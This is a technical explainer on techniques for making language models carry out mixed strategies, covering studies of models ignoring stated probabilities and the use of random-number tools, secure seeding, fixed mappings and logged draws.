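# Techniques for getting reliable randomization out of language models

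## What a model needs in order to carry out a mixed strategy

In game theory, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty. In matching pennies, the standard example, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal them simultaneously. The first player keeps both pennies if the faces match, and the second player keeps them otherwise. A first player who always shows heads loses every round once the opponent notices. One who shows heads 70 percent of the time loses, on average, 70 percent of rounds to an opponent who always shows tails. Only an even chance of heads and tails leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The same is true for the second player, so both show heads with probability one half in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing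 strategy alone.

Many real decisions have this structure. Shops time their sales unpredictably so that rivals and shoppers cannot wait for them, and tax authorities audit at random to deter evasion. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, points out that people now delegate such decisions to language models. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, describe a model that guards four servers and inspects one of them on each request, while an attacker who has studied its habits strikes the server it inspects least. The attack succeeds with probability 1 minus the smallest of the four inspection probabilities. This is 75 percent if the model inspects all four equally often, and 100 percent if there is one it never inspects.

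The right probabilities need not be equal. Suppose a guard can watch one of two storerooms each night, A with goods worth 7 and B with goods worth 3, and a thief empties whichever room he picks unless the guard is there. If the guard watches A with probability p, the thief gets 7(1 − p) on average from robbing A and 3p from robbing B. The guard does best by making these equal, at p = 0.7, which leaves the thief expecting 2.1 from either room. If the guard always watched A, the thief could get 3 by robbing B. A guard who chose by tossing a fair coin would do even worse, because the thief could then expect 3.5 from robbing A. The guard's target distribution, meaning the probabilities his choices should follow, is therefore 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

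The guard has to work out that the right probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and then go to A on about seven nights in ten, in an order nobody can predict. Foster tests language models on these two tasks separately. The test of the first task is a version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for matching on a particular action goes up. In equilibrium, that player's own probabilities stay at one half and the opponent's shift, because each player's mixture keeps the other indifferent. A model that shifts toward the action with its own bigger prize has therefore chosen the wrong strategy. For the second task, Foster removes the opponent and the prizes and tells the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, call this second task probabilistic instruction following. Randomization techniques help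 only with the second task, so a model with a perfect random-number generator can still play the wrong mixture.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software outside the network converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. This step, called token sampling, is in principle the only source of randomness, because the network itself is a fixed calculation.

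A setting called temperature controls the conversion. If the tokens A and B have scores z(A) and z(B), the sampler picks them in the ratio

P(A) / P(B) = exp( (z(A) − z(B)) / T ),

where T is the temperature. Values below 1 sharpen the probabilities, values above 1 flatten them, and at 0 the sampler always takes the likeliest token. Take a model whose scores give exactly 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the same scores give about 0.60 and 0.40, at temperature 0.5 about 0.84 and 0.16, and at 0 the answer is A every time. So even a perfectly calibrated model hits its target at one temperature only. A related setting, top-p, keeps only the likeliest tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total. With that total at 0.95, an action that should occur once in a hundred answers never occurs at all.

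In principle, the 0.7/0.3 mixture could come straight from the token sampler. At temperature 1, the network would only have to separate the two scores by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In practice the gap is far too large, and a model told to choose A with probability 0.7 usually answers A every time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured gaps of 3.75 to over 16 between the top two scores in OpenAI's GPT-4o. A gap of 14 would need a temperature near 17 to yield 70/30, but the interface they used stops at 2, where the model would still give roughly 1,100 As for every B. They conclude that the sampler randomizes well enough, but the network gives it the wrong probabilities.

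There is a further difficulty, which would remain even with better scores. The sampler picks tokens, and a mixed strategy is about actions. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", which share their first token, so the probabilities at that step carry no information about the direction. The link is looser still when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The probability of A is then a sum over every text the model might have written first:

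P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r),

where r stands for one possible stretch of reasoning. By the time the answer token comes up, the reasoning has often committed itself to A or to B, and P(A | r) is close to 1 or 0. Any randomness in the answer has to come from which reasoning the model happened to produce, and no sampler setting steers that sum toward 0.7. With some recent reasoning models the user cannot change the temperature anyway, as Misaki and Akiba note.

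The chance in token sampling normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The generator computes each number from an internal state, which it then updates for the next, so its starting value, the seed, fixes the whole sequence. Misaki and Akiba accordingly write a model's output as a function of the prompt, the temperature and the seed. If all three stay the same, so does the text. The answer can therefore be no more unpredictable than the seed, and the same holds when the model calls a generator as a tool.

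### Source, mapping and action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains mixed strategies with the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while a pursuer waits at one of them. Reasoning his way to the best bridge does not help him, because the pursuer can reason the same way. If the bridges are otherwise equally safe, he should assign each one to a side of a three-sided die, commit to taking whichever bridge comes up, and then roll. He then escapes with probability 2/3 whatever the pursuer does.

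His procedure has three parts, and a language model needs all of them too. The die is the source of randomness, meaning whatever supplies the unpredictability. The assignment of sides to bridges is the mapping, a deterministic step that turns a random number or string into an action. Then the fugitive has to go to that bridge. One random outcome used to settle one choice is a draw. For the 0.7/0.3 target the four main techniques arrange these parts as follows:

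- When the model calls a random-number tool or runs a short program, the generator behind the tool is the source, the model or its code maps any number below 0.7 to A and the rest to B, and the model answers accordingly.
- When the surrounding software (the ordinary program that calls the model and acts on its answer) puts a random number in the prompt, or a hash or nonce (a value meant for a single use), that value is the source, and the model does the mapping and gives the answer.
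- When the model works in text alone, the token sampler is the source: the model writes out a string of arbitrary characters, maps it by arithmetic, for instance by adding up character codes and letting a last digit of 0 to 6 mean A, and answers with the result.
- When developers train the model to match distributions, the token sampler is again the source, and its pick of the answer token does the work of mapping and action at once, because training has moved the probabilities of A and B to 0.7 and 0.3.

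A model needs a random number generator, a mapping from the generator's output to answers, and the ability to follow the result, and each part can fail while the others work. A generator that starts from the same seed on every call returns the same number every time. A mapping can be too coarse for its target. One roll of a six-sided die, for example, can get no closer to 0.7 than four sides out of six. The model can also fail to follow the draw. Suppose it should answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If it answers A on one in three of the draws that call for B, it answers A with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8, however good the generator is.

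### Correct frequencies and independence

To say how far a set of answers lies from its target, researchers need a measure, and a common one is total variation distance: half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The usual procedure is to send the same prompt many times, count the answers and compare their shares with the target. For a model that always answers A when the target is 0.7/0.3, the distance is

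½ × ( |1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3| ) = 0.3.

A guard who always answers A is at a distance of 0.3 from the target mixture, because three answers in ten would have to change from A to B to match the target frequencies. A guard who flips a fair coin is closer, at 0.2, but loses more to the thief. The distance measures how faithfully a player carries out the mixture, while how much a given departure hurts the player depends on the game.

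Total variation distance also doesn't depend on the order of the draws. A guard who watches A for seven nights, then B for three, and repeats this cycle has exactly the right frequencies and a total variation distance of 0. But a thief who has spotted the cycle robs B on the first seven nights and A on the other three, and collects 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 a night on average. That is twice what he gets from a guard who randomizes, and more than he gets from one who never leaves A. A mixed strategy therefore requires both frequencies that match the target and independent draws, which means that no draw gives information about another once the target distribution is known.

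Independence matters in the same way between copies of a model, which are running instances with the same weights but separate contexts. Suppose two copies each choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If they draw independently, both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree with probability 0.58. If they both use the same random draw, they always agree.

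| | Independent draws | Shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0.42 | 0 |
| Both choose B | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| The copies agree | 0.58 | 1 |
| Frequency of A for each copy alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last row shows why the two requirements are easy to confuse. Somebody who tests one copy at a time gets the same frequencies in both columns and can't tell them apart. With a shared draw, however, anyone who sees one copy's move knows the other's, which is harmful against an opponent but useful when the copies are meant to act together. Copies can also be independent and have the wrong frequencies. Two copies that always answer A are, strictly speaking, independent, because an observer who knows they always do this learns nothing about the second copy's answer from the first's.

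If the copies apply the same deterministic mapping and abide by the result, whether they act independently depends entirely on the source of their random numbers. Two copies that both receive 0.64 and compare it with a threshold of 0.7 will both choose A, and careful arithmetic makes them more certain to agree.

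## What happens when a model is simply told to choose at random

The simplest technique is to state the probabilities in the prompt and ask for one choice. Foster measured how well this works, using the task without an opponent or prizes. The prompt stated a probability for one of two letters, and Foster tested nine values from 1 to 99 percent.

Language models tend to favour certain letters and certain positions in a list, and a single fixed prompt would mix that bias with the model's response to the stated probability. Foster therefore wrote 12 versions of each prompt, using three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z). Within each pair, either letter can have the stated probability and either can come first (3 × 2 × 2 = 12). Each choice came from a new conversation, so earlier choices could not influence it.

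Foster tested six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have public weights, so Foster could run them locally at temperature 1 without a top-p cutoff. These three gave 480 replies per probability with only a letter and another 480 after written reasoning. The commercial models Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash always reasoned first and gave 120 replies per probability. The table shows how often three of the six models chose the letter assigned the stated probability.

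| Target (%) | Qwen3.8, bare letter | Qwen3.8, after reasoning | Nemotron, bare letter | Nemotron, after reasoning | Haiku, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 65 | 2 | 0 |
| 25 | 21 | 0 | 69 | 2 | 0 |
| 33 | 31 | 0 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 66 | 77 | 81 | 90 | 63 |
| 67 | 89 | 100 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| 75 | 89 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 89 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
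| 99 | 97 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

When the two letters had unequal probabilities, all six models chose the likelier one nearly every time after reasoning. Haiku, Gemini, Qwen3.8 and Gemma never chose the less likely letter in 9,600 combined replies. Luna chose it 6 times in 960 replies and Nemotron 46 times in 3,840, while correct randomization would have produced about 166 and 666.

Foster also reports each model's average error, the gap between the observed share and the target averaged over the nine probabilities. After reasoning, it was between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points for the six models. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split its answers evenly when the target was one half, would do slightly better, with an average error of 15.4 points. Most of the six failed to split their answers evenly at one half. Gemini's share there was 51 percent, but only because the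 figure averages over the two listing orders.

The bare-letter answers were more varied, but hardly better. Gemma again never chose the less likely letter. Nemotron favoured whichever letter came first in the prompt's instruction, choosing it in 56 percent of replies when its probability was 1 percent. Qwen3.8 came closest, with an average error of 9.1 points, but it chose a letter more often when the target was 1 percent than when it was 10 percent, so its lower error is partly due to noisier answers.

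Reasoning made the models keep more to one letter, but it didn't always increase their error. Qwen3.8's average error doubled to 18.4 points with reasoning, Nemotron's fell from 29.8 to 18.7, and Gemma's barely changed. All three ended up with about the same error as a player who always picks the likelier letter. Foster searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and found that Gemma described the result of an imagined draw in about 65 percent of its replies, and Nemotron in 82 percent. These imagined draws evidently did little to spread the answers.

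### A step at one half

Foster's probabilities were a third, a half and two thirds. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested values in between. Yang and Zhang told eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each value of p. The share of "1" answers plotted against p should be a straight diagonal line, but for all eight models it was close to a step. When told to answer "1" with probability 49 percent, the models answered "0" almost every time.

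Changing a stated probability by one percentage point was enough to override the models' own preferences. With "sun" and "moon" at 50 percent each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" in 98 percent of calls. Yang and Zhang ran 11 such pairs of words and then lowered the probability of the first word to 49 percent. After that change, Gemini never chose the first word in any pair. The model responds to which option has the larger number but ignores the size of the difference.

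That rule holds less well with three options. When the prompt gave "0" a probability of 50 percent, "1" 40 percent and "2" 10 percent, the share of "0" answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent across five models. Some models did not pick the most likely option, so predicting a model's answers requires testing that model.

One case in the same study comes from laboratory work. A short stretch of RNA matches two genes, A and B, equally well. So far, 1,000 other fragments have matched only A and 1,500 only B, and the final counts should reflect the genes' true activity. The right policy is to assign the fragment to A with probability 0.4. All five models worked this out in their reasoning but then almost never answered A. If a laboratory gave 1,000 such fragments to a model that always answers B, the final counts would be 1,000 for A and 2,500 for B, instead of the roughly 1,400 and 2,100 that correct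 randomization would give.

### The same failure across models and distributions

Jang and colleagues tested a wider set of target distributions, mostly on GPT-4o, with 200 calls for each target at temperature 1. On the 70/30 target, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B in all 200. On each of five structured targets, which had two to five options, the model gave the same answer in at least 98 percent of calls. One of these targets asks for 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, and the model answered 1 every time.

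When told to pick a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of calls, and only 15 of the 100 numbers ever came up. With 42 ruled out, it favoured 37 instead, giving it in 52 percent of answers. From 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97 percent of calls. Its decimal numbers between 0 and 1 averaged 0.55 and never went below 0.27 or above 0.76.

GPT-4o is an old model, but Foster's six models are much newer and behave similarly. So do the five other models that Jang and colleagues tested, with one partial exception. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came fairly close to the 70/30 target, giving its most frequent answer in 77 percent of calls. It did much worse on a target of 50, 30 and 20 percent, where it gave one answer in 94.5 percent of calls. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time on each of these targets, and when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it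 always chose 47.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, ACL 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 11 models and 15 distributions, from a biased coin to heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy. Each model generated 1,000 numbers for each distribution, each in a separate call, and a standard statistical test checked whether the numbers could have come from that distribution. The models passed only one of the 165 tests, when one of them simulated a coin with probability 0.7.

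A pass rate can make the models look worse than they are, because even small errors fail a test with 1,000 samples. A coin that should land on 1 in 70 percent of throws fails if its share of 1s is off by about four points. Most of the misses were far larger than that. For the same coin, eight of the 11 models landed about 0.3 from the target, the same distance as a model that always answers 1.

Models also choose unevenly when the random choice is part of a longer piece of writing. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, with instructions to make the correct answer equally likely to be A, B, C or D. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8 percent of questions and at D in 5.5 percent, so a student who knew no medicine could score well above chance by always answering B. The researchers also asked for image descriptions of people in coats, with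 seven colours equally likely, and 96 percent of the coats that Meta's Llama 3.3 described were green.

### Why a higher temperature does not repair it

Raising the temperature is one possible fix because it flattens the token probabilities, but whether it can work depends on how far apart the tokens' scores are to begin with. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the top two scores in GPT-4o. Adding the 70/30 instruction to a prompt that had no instruction about probabilities made the answer more certain, widening the gap from 6.50 to 14.75.

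These gaps are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At temperature 1, a gap of 14.75 means roughly 2.5 million As for every B. To get 70/30 from a given gap, the temperature T has to satisfy

exp( gap / T ) = 0.7 / 0.3, so T = gap / ln(0.7/0.3) = gap / 0.847.

A gap of 14 therefore needs a temperature of 16.5, and the measured gap of 14.75 needs 17.4.

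Even if the interface allowed temperatures that high, the right one would differ from target to target. For a distribution of 50, 30 and 20 percent, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 3.75 between the top two scores, so getting those two options into the right ratio would take a temperature of about 7. For a five-way target that starts with 40 and 30 percent, the gap was over 16, and the temperature would have to be at least 56. Someone would have to measure the scores and set the temperature for each prompt, and anyone who can do that already knows enough to draw the answer without the model.

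A high temperature also increases the weight of every other token in the vocabulary relative to A. In an invented but realistic example, 100,000 tokens have scores about 30 below that of A. At temperature 1 they are negligible. At temperature 17, each has about 17 percent of A's weight, and together they outweigh A by about 17,000 to 1, so the model would almost never produce an allowed letter.

Early signs of this appear at ordinary settings. Foster raised the temperature in steps for the bare-letter answers and rejected any setting at which fewer than 95 percent of replies were valid. Nemotron fell below 95 percent at 1.25, Qwen3.8 at 1.5 and Gemma at 2. Up to that point, Gemma chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 answers where the letters had unequal probabilities.

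Qwen3.8's average error did fall as the temperature rose, from 17.6 points at 0.25 to 9.1 at 1, before rising slightly to 9.5 at 1.25. At 1.25, it chose the less likely letter in 19.8 percent of replies across the unequal targets combined, close to the correct 17.3 percent. But its rates for individual targets were still wrong, because a higher temperature pushes the answers toward an even split whatever the prompt asks for. At every temperature, each of the three models missed at least five of the nine targets by more than chance would explain.

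Raising the temperature helps even less when reasoning is switched on. When Yang and Zhang set Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, to its maximum temperature of 2, the step at one half did not move. Adjusting top-p doesn't help either, because it can only remove unlikely tokens.

### Showing the model its earlier choices

If a model keeps answering A, showing it a record of its answers might let it correct itself. Foster tried this with sequences of ten choices under the same stated probabilities. Before each choice, the prompt listed all the previous ones in order. Control sequences ran without the list.

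When the target was one half, the record corrected the frequencies for five of the six models. Luna's share of the named letter fell from 94 percent to 55, and Gemma's from 74 to 50. But these five models switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive choices, while independent draws would switch half the time. An opponent who always bet on a switch would be right at least four times in five. Nemotron switched less often, and its share of the named letter stayed at 65 percent.

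The totals were too regular as well. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, and so did 46 of Qwen3.8's. For ten independent tosses of a fair coin, the chance of an exact five-five split is

C(10, 5) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 252 / 1024 ≈ 0.25,

so about 12 sequences in 48 should come out that way. The chance that all 48 do is less than one in 10²⁹. In sequences like these, anybody who has seen nine choices knows the tenth.

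Alternating can't produce an unequal mixture, and the models behaved differently when asked for one. Haiku, Luna, Gemini and Nemotron went back to choosing the more likely letter nearly every time. Gemma and Qwen3.8 filled a quota instead. With a target of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41, where independent draws would again give about 12. Over all the unequal targets, though, these two models still chose the less likely letter only about half as often as they should have, and they almost never chose it first in a sequence, when there were no earlier choices on record.

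Telling a model about its bias does not do much better. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a summary of how often it had given each answer over 200 runs, with a note that these frequencies were far from the target. On the 70/30 target, its answers did not change. A prompt that named the bias and told the model to counteract it reduced the total variation distance on that target from 0.30 to 0.125, but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on a five-way target that puts most of its weight on the two ends.

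### Asking for many choices in one response

A model that writes several choices in one response also has its earlier choices in its context, and the result is similar. Yang and Zhang asked for two answers per call. With a target of 49 percent, the first answer was almost always "0", as before, and the second was almost always "1". The average was about right, but both answers were predictable. With ten answers per call, the overall average moved close to the target, but even the tenth answer on its own missed it.

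The counts were again too even. With a 15 percent target for "1", ten independent draws contain exactly one "1" about 35 percent of the time and three or more about 18 percent. Most of the models Yang and Zhang tested produced exactly one "1" in the great majority of runs. Qwen 3 was the exception, producing no "1" in nearly all of its runs.

Longer lists can match the target distribution very closely. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20 outcomes per response and found total variation distances of at most 0.05 on all five targets, compared with 0.30 to 0.74 for single answers. But the ten lists for each target were nearly identical, even in order, so a user who always takes the seventh item usually gets the same answer. For a fair coin, the model mostly alternated between heads and tails.

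In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, the models also wrote 1,000 numbers in a single response. The best model passed on 40 percent of the distributions and the median model on 7 percent, an improvement on the near-total failure in separate calls. The tests measure only how often each value occurs, not the order, so a pass does not mean that the numbers were independent. The lists from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, the two models followed to 2,000 numbers, drifted further from the target after about 1,000.

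Ordinary software can get a usable draw from such a list by picking one item at random. If the list has the right proportions, the pick has the right probabilities. All the unpredictability then comes from the software, and the list only restates probabilities already in the prompt. Giving the model a random number is simpler, and in Foster's task, access to a random-number tool reduced every model's average error to 3 points or less.

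## Drawing a number with a code interpreter or a random-number tool

A random-number tool is a function in the surrounding software that the model can call. When the model calls it, the software draws a number and adds it to the conversation, and the model continues writing. With a code interpreter, the model instead writes a short program, usually in Python. The provider runs the program in a sandbox (a computing environment isolated from other systems) and returns whatever it prints.

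The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the probabilities and the mapping from numbers to actions, and write both down.
2. Draw one number, uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Compare it with the cut points in the mapping.
4. Take the action whose range contains the number.
5. Log the probabilities, the mapping, the number and the action.

For the 0.7/0.3 target there is one cut point, at 0.7, so 0.64 means A and 0.83 means B.

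The mapping from numbers to outcomes has to be fixed before the draw, because more than one mapping gives the right probabilities. "A if the number is below 0.7" and "A if the number is at least 0.3" both produce A 70% of the time, but 0.83 gives B under the first rule and A under the second. If a model picks between these rules after seeing the number, its bias can affect the result. A model that favors A could justify it every time, since every number satisfies at least one of the two conditions, and one that favors B could justify it for any number below 0.3 or from 0.7 up, which is 60% of the time instead of 30%.

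With more actions, the cut points are running totals of the probabilities. If the actions have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then

cᵢ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵢ, and the model takes action i when cᵢ₋₁ ≤ u < cᵢ,

where u is the number drawn and c₀ is 0. For A, B and C at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cut points are 0.5 and 0.8. A number below 0.5 means A, a number from 0.5 up to 0.8 means B, and anything higher means C. A draw of 0.64 therefore means B.

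An easy mistake is to compare the number with each action's probability in turn. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this means choosing A if the number is below 0.5, otherwise B if it is below 0.3, and otherwise C. Any number that fails the first test is at least 0.5 and also fails the second, so B never occurs and C is chosen in half of all draws. Rounding can also leave part of the range unassigned. For example, three equal actions written as 0.33 each leave out the top hundredth, so it is safest to assign the rest of the range to the last action.

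### Foster's test of a random-number tool

Foster repeated the stated-probability task with a tool that took no inputs and returned one uniform random number. In the prompt, Foster told the models they could use the tool if they found it useful, with up to four draws per decision, but gave no advice about thresholds. The commercial models called the tool through their providers' standard function-calling interfaces. The three local models called it by ending a message with a fixed line of text, and Foster's software returned the number.

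Although the tool was optional, the six models used it in all but 34 of 16,200 decisions. The table compares their average errors, in percentage points, with and without the tool. It also shows how often they chose the less likely letter when they had the tool and the probabilities were unequal.

| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Error expected from exact play | Less likely letter chosen | Expected |
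|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 179 of 960 | 166 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 178 of 960 | 166 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 168 of 960 | 166 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 663 of 3,840 | 666 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 667 of 3,840 | 666 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 667 of 3,840 | 666 |

Even a perfect randomizer misses its targets in a finite sample. In 120 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from 50% by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Over Foster's nine targets, a perfect randomizer would miss by about 2.5 points with 120 replies per target and by 1.3 with 480. The errors that remained with the tool are therefore about as large as chance alone would produce.

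The counts of the less likely letter fit too. The commercial models' totals typically vary by about 11 in either direction by chance, so 179 is unremarkable. The local models' totals typically vary by about 22, and all three were within three of the expected count. That is closer than usually happens by chance, so a repeat would probably not match as well.

The draws were also accurate for small probabilities. When the target was 1 percent, five of the six models chose the named letter in 0.8 to 1.0 percent of replies. Haiku chose it in 3.3 percent, or 4 of 120 replies.

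Foster also checked how the models turned numbers into letters. They nearly always chose the named letter if the number was below its stated probability. Almost all the other answers fitted the mirror-image rule, which assigns the named letter to the top of the range. Only eight answers, all from Qwen3.8, fitted neither rule.

This check can't detect anything when the target is one half, because the two rules are then exact opposites and every answer fits one of them. Gemma's answers fitted the mirror rule in 201 of 480 decisions at one half, compared with 31 of 3,840 at the other targets. The data don't show whether it sometimes picked its rule after getting the number. If it did, the effect on the frequencies was small, since it chose the named letter 48.5 percent of the time.

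Foster notes that the tool condition also added a paragraph to the prompt and gave the model another turn to write, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number. But the answers followed the numbers so closely that anything else is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Some of the trouble came from the surrounding software. In Nemotron's first run, only 85.5 percent of the first 3,024 decisions, including those in the matching-pennies game, were valid. Most of the invalid replies either hit the length limit or put the request for a number in bold or code formatting, which the software did not recognise. Foster doubled the length limit, made the software accept formatted requests and restarted the run.

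Some models run in software that deletes their reasoning between turns, and that reasoning may include the mapping from numbers to actions. After the draw, Gemma and Nemotron had the number and their earlier visible text, but not the reasoning that preceded the draw. A model can easily reconstruct the mapping from two letters and one stated probability. With several actions, it should write the cut points in the visible part of its message before requesting a number, or it may have to invent the mapping after the draw.

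### When the model writes the code

A developer chooses the generator once for a dedicated tool, whereas a model using a code interpreter chooses the function, the seed and the mapping each time. The sandbox determines how Python starts up.

Gu and colleagues asked three Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, for a uniformly random digit from 0 to 9 in separate calls, and told them in the prompt that they could write and run code. The models wrote much the same program each time, calling Python's random.randint, usually without setting a seed.

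On an ordinary computer that program would work, because Python's random module takes a seed from the operating system when the program doesn't set one. In the sandbox, the output was close to deterministic. Gu and colleagues plot how often each digit came up on a scale that runs to 800, while an even spread over their usual 1,024 calls would put every digit near 102. They suggest that the environment may have set the same seed at each launch. If so, every call would have received the first number of the same sequence, because each one started a new interpreter.

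A fixed seed can make a model repeat the same choice. With seed 42, Python's generator always begins 0.639, 0.025, 0.275, 0.223, 0.736. A model that chooses A for numbers below 0.7 and B otherwise would choose A four times and then B if it kept the same interpreter running. If it got a fresh interpreter with that seed for each decision, it would draw 0.639 and choose A every time, just as if it had no tool.

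The same thing happens if the model writes the seed into its own code, as programmers often do to make results repeatable. Asking it to make up a different seed each time doesn't solve this. Gu and colleagues had models invent a seed and simulate the generator in text, and the models favoured certain seeds.

To fix the sandbox problem, Gu and colleagues told the models to seed the generator differently on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro reliably included the seeding line, and its digits then followed the target. The Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left it out, and their results were biased to varying degrees. Some digits also came up too often when several runs happened at almost the same moment.

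The clock is a poor source of randomness. If the code seeds its generator with the time rounded to whole seconds, an opponent who knows the minute in which the model chose has only 60 seeds to try.

### Operating-system randomness or a seeded generator

It is better to tell the model to use the operating system's own random numbers. The operating system collects unpredictable events from the hardware, such as the exact timing of signals, and uses them to drive a generator that outsiders can't predict. Python programs can reach it through the secrets module. For the 0.7/0.3 target the whole program is:

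```
import secrets
n = secrets.randbelow(1000)
print(n, "A" if n < 700 else "B")
```

The function returns a whole number from 0 to 999, and 700 of those 1,000 values are below 700. The program prints both the number and the letter, so there is a record of the draw. The secrets module has no seed to set, so fixing a seed for Python's random module doesn't affect it. Gu and colleagues tested the clock, not this module, so the argument for using the module is based on how operating systems work, not on an experiment with language models. That argument doesn't always hold, since sandboxes cloned from one saved image can start with identical internal states.

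The choice of function can introduce errors. Python's randint includes both endpoints, so randint(0, 10) has 11 possible values. A program that answers A when the result is below 7 gives A a probability of 7/11, or about 0.64.

Python's random module uses a generator called the Mersenne Twister. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive raw outputs can work out its internal state and predict all the later ones. An opponent who sees only which action the model took learns much less from each draw, so a repeated seed is the more serious danger for most uses.

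The one advantage of a seeded generator is that somebody can check the draws afterwards. Foster's software computed a separate seed for each draw from a master seed, an identifier for the decision and the position of the draw within it. The model never saw any of these. After the experiment, an audit program regenerated every number and compared it with the record. Nobody can regenerate a number that came from operating-system randomness, so the log is the only evidence of what the model received. Anyone using a seeded scheme against a real opponent would have to keep the master seed secret for as long as the draws matter.

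### What persists between calls

Whether a fixed seed does harm depends on whether the generator keeps its state from one draw to the next.

| | Fixed seed | Seed from the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh interpreter for every draw | The same number every time | A new, unpredictable number |
| One interpreter for all draws | Different numbers, but the same sequence in every session | A new, unpredictable number |

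The major providers handle this differently. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the tool runs in a container, a self-contained virtual machine. By default, a request either starts a new container or reuses an active one from earlier in the conversation. A developer can also create a container and name it in each request. After 20 minutes without use, the container expires and everything in Python's memory is lost, including the state of any random-number generator. A model that makes a decision every half hour therefore starts with a new generator each time.

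Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a stricter default, in which each request gets a new container unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one. A reused container keeps its files. It keeps the Python interpreter's memory only in versions of the tool from January 2026 onward, and only when the developer has also set up programmatic tool calling, which lets code in the container call other tools. Otherwise the model saves a program as a file and runs it with a command, which starts a new interpreter even in a reused container. Anthropic saves a container's state after about five minutes without use and restores it when another request needs it, for up to 30 days.

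Files that persist between requests can cause a different error. In Anthropic's example of container reuse, one request saves a random number to a file and a later request reads it back. This is a convenient way to log a draw, but if the model reads the old number for a new decision instead of drawing again, the two decisions are no longer independent.

Developers can use Google's Agent Runtime service to create a sandbox for an agent beforehand. Google says the agent can then run code on uploaded data several times without reloading it, but the state of a random-number generator may not persist between runs. With Gemini's built-in tool, the model decides when to run code, according to Google Cloud's *Code execution*.

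Because the outcome depends on these details, a developer shouldn't rely on a container to preserve a generator's state. Gu and colleagues propose giving the model a stateful sampler, a tool that keeps its state between calls. The model would not have to write a program or choose a seed, and each call would continue the sequence where the previous one stopped. They did not test this hypothesis.

The proposal should prevent the repeated first number if the state is stored outside the sandbox and the first seed is unpredictable. Foster's tool works similarly. The surrounding software tracked the current decision and draw, and the models came as close to their targets as exact play would. A function that gets each number from the operating system is simpler, because the operating system already maintains its generator's state.

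### One draw or several

One draw is enough to choose among any number of actions. Extra draws are risky because a model biased toward one action can redraw until it gets that action. Suppose the intended probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If the model redraws once whenever the first draw gives B, it chooses A with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. With four draws allowed, as in Foster's experiment, the probability could reach 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 0.99.

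The models Foster tested requested more than one number in only 47 of 48,600 valid decisions across the stated-probability task and the matching-pennies game (where some models often didn't draw at all). A limit of one draw would have affected almost none of their decisions, and it would prevent a model from drawing again and choosing among the results. If the software allows more draws, it should log every number, including the ones the model didn't use.

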